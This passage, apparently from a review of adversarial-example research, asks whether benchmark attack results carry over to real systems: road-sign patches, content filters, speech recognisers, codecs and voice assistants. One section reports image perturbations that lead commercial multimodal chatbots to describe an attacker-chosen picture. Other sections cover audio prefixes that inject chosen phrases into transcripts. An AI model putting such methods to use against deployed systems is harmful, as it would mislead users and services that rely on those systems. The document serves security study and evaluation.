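The results so far mostly assume that the attacker makes small changes to an existing picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real situations in which attackers would have to limit themselves to changes people can't notice, and found no compelling one. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who uploads a banned picture only needs other users to understand it, so they can crop it, add a border or pick a different picture.

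An attacker who can choose any picture may not need to alter one, because they can try ordinary pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Defending the classifier makes this attack easier. The top defended CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, so the attack would take about 16 tries on average, compared with about 200 for the best ordinary classifier, which gets 0.5% wrong.

There is also direct evidence that resistance to small changes doesn't always extend to other changes. Li and colleagues tested their models with six kinds of attack that most of the models had not been trained against. Robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget was a good guide to robust accuracy at a larger budget, under ℓ2, and when the attacker changed the picture's colours. On CIFAR-10 it was almost no guide to robust accuracy under attacks that bend the picture slightly, or under one of the two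 attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 70.7% under the usual attack but averaged 35.8% over the six others, while a model in 70th place scored 53.8% and averaged 46.2%. The two aims don't have to conflict, since the second-ranked model scored 69.5% under the usual attack and averaged 46.7% over the others.

The usual reply is that resistance to small changes is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. If Δ is the set of small changes and Δ′ is a larger set that includes them, then

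robust accuracy under Δ′ ≤ robust accuracy under Δ

because every attack allowed under Δ is also allowed under Δ′. A classifier that fails at 8/255 must therefore also fail against anyone who can make changes of that size and larger ones. This is correct for an attacker who uploads a file and controls every pixel. It doesn't apply to someone who has to put a sticker on a road sign, because the camera, the angle and the light would probably wipe out a change of 8/255. Nor does it say how likely a real attacker is to find the change that works.

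Kouni and colleagues argue that the limit they use in place of ℓ∞ is closer to human perception. That limit may make the attacks more natural, but it still assumes an attacker who controls the pixels and wants to keep the picture looking much the same.

### Stickers on road signs

An adversarial patch is a sticker or printed pattern that makes a classifier or object detector misread whatever it is attached to. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

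Testing patches outdoors is expensive, and pasting them onto photographs by computer is often unrealistic. *REAP* (2022), by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, is a compromise. It uses real street photographs with more than 14,000 traffic signs, and records the position and lighting of each sign so that a program can add a patch with the right perspective and brightness. The researchers found that patches were probably less of a threat than earlier studies had suggested, and that success in simpler simulations didn't predict success under these more realistic conditions. Since even simulations designed for patches predicted this poorly, success rates for invisible changes on ImageNet are unlikely to predict it better.

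### The cost of being noticed

An attacker without a good surrogate can query the target itself. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that the usual practice of counting every query equally is a mistake. Many security systems are built to catch bad content and may slow down or suspend an attacker's account each time they flag a query, so ten flagged queries could harm the attacker more than a thousand that look innocent.

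"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" found that existing attacks, which search along the boundary between two labels, make many bad queries, meaning queries that a filter flags and that can get an attacker banned. Its redesigned attacks make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer bad queries, but often need many more queries overall. A low query count on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that an attack would be practical against a content filter, because no ImageNet label gets an attacker banned.

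### What attackers and companies do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tricks. One of their cases is a system that looks at web pages to find fake login pages. The pages that got past it used methods such as blurring, cropping or stretching a company's logo, which require no knowledge of the classifier's gradient. They say this is one reason security staff have not prioritised defences against the attacks in research papers.

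This kind of evidence is incomplete, because investigators are more likely to recognise a crude attack than a subtle one. Attackers may also adopt more advanced methods once simple ones stop working or the advanced tools become easier to use. Still, the evidence suggests that a company with limited time should first test its classifier on blurred and cropped pictures.

For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how their systems were set up, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six kinds of attack that researchers study most. Each kind could apply to some real systems, but researchers often gave attackers more information than they would usually have in practice. This affects white-box scores most, but also transfer attacks whose surrogates were trained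 on the target's training data.

### Commercial models that describe pictures

Recent studies show that small changes to pictures can mislead commercial chatbots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered pictures to make a chatbot describe a different picture they had chosen. They used only public models that match images with text, and had no access to the chatbots' weights. They report success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

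Resistance varied widely between companies' models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an improved method with the 2025 method on newer models. The improved method raised the success rate from 98 to 100% on GPT-5, from 83 to 97% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 8 to 30% on Anthropic's Claude 4. All three companies have since released newer models, so the figures don't describe their current products.

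These attacks resemble ImageNet research in that they follow gradients on surrogates, keep each pixel within an ℓ∞ limit and use pictures from the 2017 ImageNet attack contest. The basic method has therefore carried over to commercial systems much better than critics of small changes might have expected. The success rates are not directly comparable with ImageNet results, because the attackers used a budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and their surrogates were not ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Success is also less clear-cut than a wrong label, because another language model judged whether the chatbot's description matched the chosen picture.

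## Do LibriSpeech results hold for other speech and for systems in use?

Most LibriSpeech attack results come from altered files of English audiobooks, and the attacker usually has the recogniser's weights. Researchers have also tried some attacks on Mandarin speech, through loudspeakers and on commercial services. Attacks designed for those conditions often work, but an attack's success rate on LibriSpeech files is a poor guide to its success elsewhere.

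### How the recordings affect an attack

LibriSpeech's speakers read from a text, so they mostly spoke in whole sentences, with few hesitations and no interruptions. Recognisers handle such speech well, which probably makes untargeted attacks look weaker than they would on conversation. The clean test set adds to this effect because its speakers are those an earlier recogniser transcribed accurately.

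The old books in LibriSpeech could make attacks harder or easier, depending on the recogniser's training data. A recogniser trained on LibriSpeech has learned which words tend to follow each other in such books, which may help it recover a damaged word. An attacker may also find it harder to make this recogniser output a modern command than a sentence from another novel. A recogniser trained on everyday speech has had fewer old-fashioned phrases in its training data, so its transcription of LibriSpeech could be easier to disrupt.

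Listeners may notice faint noise in a quiet audiobook recording that they would miss in a café, so the attack seems easier to detect in the audiobook. But the café's background noise could also spoil the attacker's carefully placed changes.

LibriSpeech clearly makes attacks easier by giving the attacker the whole recording and its transcript in advance, which someone attacking live speech doesn't have. Its use of English probably makes attacks harder, since many recognisers have more training data in English than in other languages. These are mostly predictions, because studies that use other speech tend to change several things at once.

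### Does accuracy on LibriSpeech predict accuracy elsewhere?

The best recognisers now make very few mistakes on LibriSpeech. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports a word error rate (WER) of 1.23% on test-clean for Alibaba's own recogniser, or about one error per 81 words. The other recognisers in its comparison have published WERs of 0.67% to 1.63%. Whisper-small, which Liao and colleagues attacked, makes almost four times as many mistakes as Alibaba's recogniser.

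Alibaba also ran other companies' services on several datasets. FLEURS is a multilingual collection of sentences read aloud. The last column gives the average result for seven Asian languages from another collection, GigaSpeechBench, with errors measured in characters instead of words for three of them.

| Recogniser | LibriSpeech test-clean | LibriSpeech test-other | FLEURS, English | Seven Asian languages |
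|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | 1.23% | 2.19% | 4.72% | 15.09% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.58% | 3.87% | 5.79% | 41.89% |
| Azure MAI-Transcribe-2 | 1.68% | 3.13% | 5.38% | 26.52% |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 2.17% | 5.10% | 7.48% | 23.11% |
| Doubao-ASR | 3.36% | 4.46% | 6.50% | 22.76% |

Within English, LibriSpeech predicts the ranking of the services fairly well but their error rates poorly. Four of the five make more than three times as many errors on FLEURS as on test-clean. Across languages, the ranking does not hold either. Doubao-ASR rises from last place on test-clean to second on the Asian languages, while GPT-4o Transcribe drops from second place to last.

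Test-clean also doesn't show large improvements. Alibaba's previous version had a WER of 1.19%, almost the same as the new one's, but the new version cut the average error on the seven Asian languages by a third, from 22.50%.

Some of the low scores may come from fitting the benchmark. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) call it well established that scores on standard datasets overstate how well recognisers do in practice, citing the paper that introduced Whisper, among others. They also cite a 2021 study by Tatiana Likhomanenko and colleagues on one source of error between datasets, their different spelling and formatting conventions.

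Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open recognisers for signs that a model had learned patterns specific to one dataset. In one test, they silenced a spoken number and checked whether the recogniser wrote it anyway. The top models did so about 40% of the time on LibriSpeech. Some of that must be guessing from context, so they repeated the test on 2026 recordings by 14 new LibriVox readers, made after the models were trained. Several models recovered numbers slightly less often on the new recordings.

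Another test used pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", which sound alike and both appear in LibriSpeech's transcripts. Eight of the 11 recognisers matched the transcript's spelling more often than chance would explain. Lebryk and colleagues attribute this to cues in the sound, though the wording of an old book might also indicate the spelling.

This could affect attack scores, because noise may remove the cues. On recordings from the European Parliament, one recogniser, Canary-Qwen, reproduced 22% of the errors in the reference transcripts. With random noise at 10 dB it reproduced only 3%, although the noise had little effect on overall WER. If an attack on LibriSpeech had the same effect, researchers would count the lost advantage as damage to the recogniser's ability to understand speech. Lebryk and colleagues ran no attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it is probably small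 on LibriSpeech because its transcripts are more accurate.

### The same attacks on Mandarin speech

Liao and colleagues ran their six attacks on both LibriSpeech and AISHELL-1, a collection of about 170 hours of Mandarin speech. They attacked a version of Whisper-small in each language. The table gives WER for English and the share of wrong characters for Mandarin, first with no defence and then with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from the audio before recognition.

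| Attack | English | Mandarin | English, filtered | Mandarin, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.29% | 6.45% | 10.03% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 94.47% | 7.52% | 6.74% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 80.36% | 42.04% | 43.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 79.87% | 39.24% | 51.71% |
| Liao and colleagues' attack | 75.43% | 72.25% | 68.39% | 72.10% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 69.01% | 16.28% | 26.30% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 53.11% | 14.88% | 36.04% |

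Without a defence, the six attacks come in the same order in both languages. The order also stayed the same under two of the eight defences the study tried. Under five others, only neighbouring attacks swapped places, as with the low-pass filter. Under the last, the top three attacks came in reverse order, but they had been within 1.2 points of each other on LibriSpeech. Most of the attacks that changed places had been less than three points apart on LibriSpeech. The one large exception was with a defence called WaveGuard, where VMI-FGSM was 23 points ahead of MI-FGSM in English and 2 points behind it in Mandarin.

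This is decent evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on English, at least for undefended models, but it comes from one study and two closely related models. AISHELL-1, like LibriSpeech, is read speech, so the comparison doesn't test conversation.

Some of the Mandarin figures also look wrong. A failed attack should leave the error rate about the same, but with three of the defences the recogniser made fewer errors under Muting Whisper than with no attack. With AudioPure, one of the three, the error rate was 27.67% on ordinary speech and 5.96% on attacked speech.

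### Loudspeakers, rooms and timing

An attacker who can't edit the audio file has to play a sound near the microphone. The loudspeaker distorts the sound, the room adds echoes, and background noise mixes in. In 2019, Qin and colleagues could make a speech recognizer output a sentence they chose in simulated rooms, but their attack didn't fully work through a real loudspeaker.

More recent attacks do better. Liao and colleagues played 100 attacked English sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The attacked speech had a WER of 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for ordinary speech played the same way, so the equipment caused few of the errors. They kept the volume fixed and pointed the phone at the loudspeaker, conditions about as favourable as a real room allows. The attack was also untargeted, which is easier than Qin and colleagues' task.

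In that test the attacker still prepared the whole recording in advance. Noise made for one sentence is useless against live speech, and noise that must line up with particular words will usually play at the wrong time.

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) avoid the timing problem by putting a short sound before the speech, using the same sound for every sentence. For each of 13 open recognisers, they use LibriSpeech's development recordings to find sounds with different effects, then test those sounds on its test recordings.

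One kind of attack sound makes the transcript begin with a phrase the attacker chose and leaves the rest mostly intact. It worked on 97.6% of recordings on average. Another kind replaces the whole transcript, and worked on 93.4%. This second kind relies on recognisers that produce text piece by piece and predict when it should end. If the sound makes the recogniser write the attacker's sentence and then stop, the recogniser never transcribes the real speech. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight models.

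They then trained new sounds to work despite echoes and background noise, and played them through a loudspeaker in an office, a flat and a car. The average success rates were 91.5% for the opening phrase and 89.5% for the full replacement. In a moving car, the rates fell to between 73% and 83%.

The small drop in success rate from audio files to rooms is impressive, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The physical tests covered three recognisers instead of 13 and used different phrases. They also repeated a few speech recordings many times, two in the rooms and one in the car. In the rooms, the attacker's loudspeaker was within 20 cm of the laptop. A further test on one recogniser, with five people talking live, also had high success rates.

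Liu and colleagues shaped the attack sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. But listeners rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds.

### Compression and telephone lines

Calls and voice messages usually pass through a codec, a program that compresses sound by discarding detail. This could also remove an attacker's noise. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested this on 1,000 clips from test-clean. They ran PGD against each recogniser without considering any codec, limiting the noise to 0.1% of the loudest possible sample, and then compressed the attacked clips.

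| Compression | WER, Whisper base | WER, wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Three neural codecs | 8.94–11.07% | 5.17–6.28% |

Compression cut Whisper's errors by at least half. But wav2vec 2.0 made more errors on attacked audio after MP3 or Opus compression than before it, presumably because the compression damaged the speech. The researchers set both codecs to data rates well below those of an ordinary internet call, so a normal call would probably remove less of the attack and less of the speech.

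The neural codecs did best because of how they store sound. A network turns the sound into a list of numbers, and the codec replaces these with entries from learned lists of codes. Each list stores what the previous one left over:

q_k = the code in list k nearest to r_k, and r_{k+1} = r_k − q_k

Suppose the codec has to store 0.83, and its first list contains 0, 0.5 and 1. The nearest code is 1, which leaves a remainder of −0.17. If the second list contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the nearest code is −0.2, so the codec stores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Changing 0.83 to 0.84 has no effect, because the codec still stores 0.8. With more lists, the codec keeps more of both the speech and the attack. When the attacker ignored the codec, a medium number of lists often gave the fewest errors.

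An attacker who knows about the codec can account for it, but the codec hides the gradient, much as rounding colour values does for image classifiers. A common workaround is to compute the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. Even with a limit five times as large, an attack using this workaround left Whisper's WER at about 7% with the neural codecs, compared with 22% for Opus and 59% for MP3.

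That result came from a weak search, which made the neural codecs look safer than they were. Prescott and colleagues then gave the attack a usable gradient by replacing the nearest code, during the search only, with an average of all the codes in a list, weighted towards the nearer ones. The new attack caused far more errors when the codec used a small or medium number of lists, and the advantage of a medium number largely disappeared.

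None of these studies tested attacks over a telephone line. A traditional line removes most sound above about 3,400 Hz, while LibriSpeech's audio goes up to 8,000 Hz. Liao and colleagues came closest with a low-pass filter, which greatly weakened PGD and Muting Whisper but hardly affected their own attack. A real call also adds compression and lost data, and the studies didn't test these effects together.

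### Commercial recognisers

Attacks on a company's private speech recogniser usually have to be built on a public model and then work on the private one. Earlier studies on open models disagreed about how often this happens, and two 2025 studies tested it on commercial services. Both counted an attack as successful if about half or more of the characters in the transcript were wrong.

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, built Carlini and Wagner's attack on a public model, DeepSpeech2, using 200 LibriSpeech clips. The attack succeeded on every clip against that model, which is the usual LibriSpeech test. It succeeded on fewer of the same clips against recognisers the attacker hadn't seen: 12.5% for the service of the Chinese company Alibaba, 26% for that of another Chinese company, iFlytek,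 and 29.5% for Whisper-large-v3. The noise was fairly loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 9 dB.

They then changed the attack so that the altered clip also resembled a recording of the target sentence in the early layers of a separate speech network. These layers describe basic properties of the sound and should depend less on any one recogniser. The rates rose to 38.5% for Alibaba, 62% for iFlytek and 60% for Whisper, with almost the same SNR.

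The second study, *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), presents its attack as privacy protection for people who don't want eavesdroppers to transcribe their calls automatically. The attack converts speech into a network's internal description, adds the same change for every clip and generates new speech from the result. The researchers found the change using 500 LibriSpeech clips and DeepSpeech2, then tested it on 2,000 clips from VCTK, another collection of read English. It succeeded on 90.6% of clips for Google's service, 77.8% for Amazon's, 80.1% for iFlytek's and 81.1% for Alibaba's, averaging about 82%. An attack developed on LibriSpeech can work on other speakers and on private recognisers.

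But these figures are for one target phrase, which was used to guide the search. With ten phrases, the success rate on iFlytek ranged from 56% to 82% and averaged 71%. The changes are also easy to hear. Forty-nine listeners rated the sound quality of the altered clips 2.9 out of 5 on average, though three earlier attacks scored much lower.

Jin, Cao and colleagues also played altered speech to three voice assistants from different distances, ten times each.

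| Distance | Google Assistant | Amazon Alexa | Apple Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 cm | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 cm | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Of the 90 attempts, 62 worked. With ten attempts per cell, most differences between cells could be chance, but the overall drop from 24 of 30 at 10 cm to 16 of 30 at 50 cm probably isn't. People often speak to such devices from across a room, much farther than any distance tested.

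Liu and colleagues haven't tested their short sounds on closed commercial recognisers. In one demonstration, though, they attacked an open-source voice assistant while Zoom transcribed the same conversation. The attacker's phrase appeared in the assistant's transcript but not in Zoom's. They present this as evidence that people wouldn't hear the phrase. It also means the attack didn't transfer to Zoom in this one case.

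### Languages, accents and gender

Attacks have worked on recognisers for Mandarin, German, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic as well as English. It is still unclear whether recognisers for any of these languages are easier to attack, because the studies used different models and noise limits. Even Liao and colleagues, who compared two languages, counted words in one and characters in the other. Liu and colleagues tested only English and left other languages to future work.

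Ordinary accuracy varies widely between languages and dialects, so attack results probably do too. On Alibaba's own test recordings of 16 Chinese dialects, its recogniser got 10.38% of characters wrong on average and 19.21% for the Wenzhou dialect. Two competing services, neither of which lists Wenzhou as a supported dialect, got about two-thirds of its characters wrong. An untargeted attack could add few errors to transcripts that are already so inaccurate.

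None of the attack studies described here compares success rates for men and women in its main results. LibriSpeech could support a rough comparison, because test-clean has 20 speakers of each sex. If an attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across speakers, the gap between the sexes would have to exceed about 9 points (1.96 × 15 × √(2/20)) to be unlikely to arise by chance.

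The evidence on accents is even thinner. LibriSpeech doesn't label accents, and its clean half was meant to favour speakers who sound closer to US English. VCTK includes a range of English accents, but Jin, Cao and colleagues give their main results for all speakers together. In Liu and colleagues' live test, the attack worked on both native and non-native speakers, but the test had only five people, three men and two women, which is too few to separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual voice.
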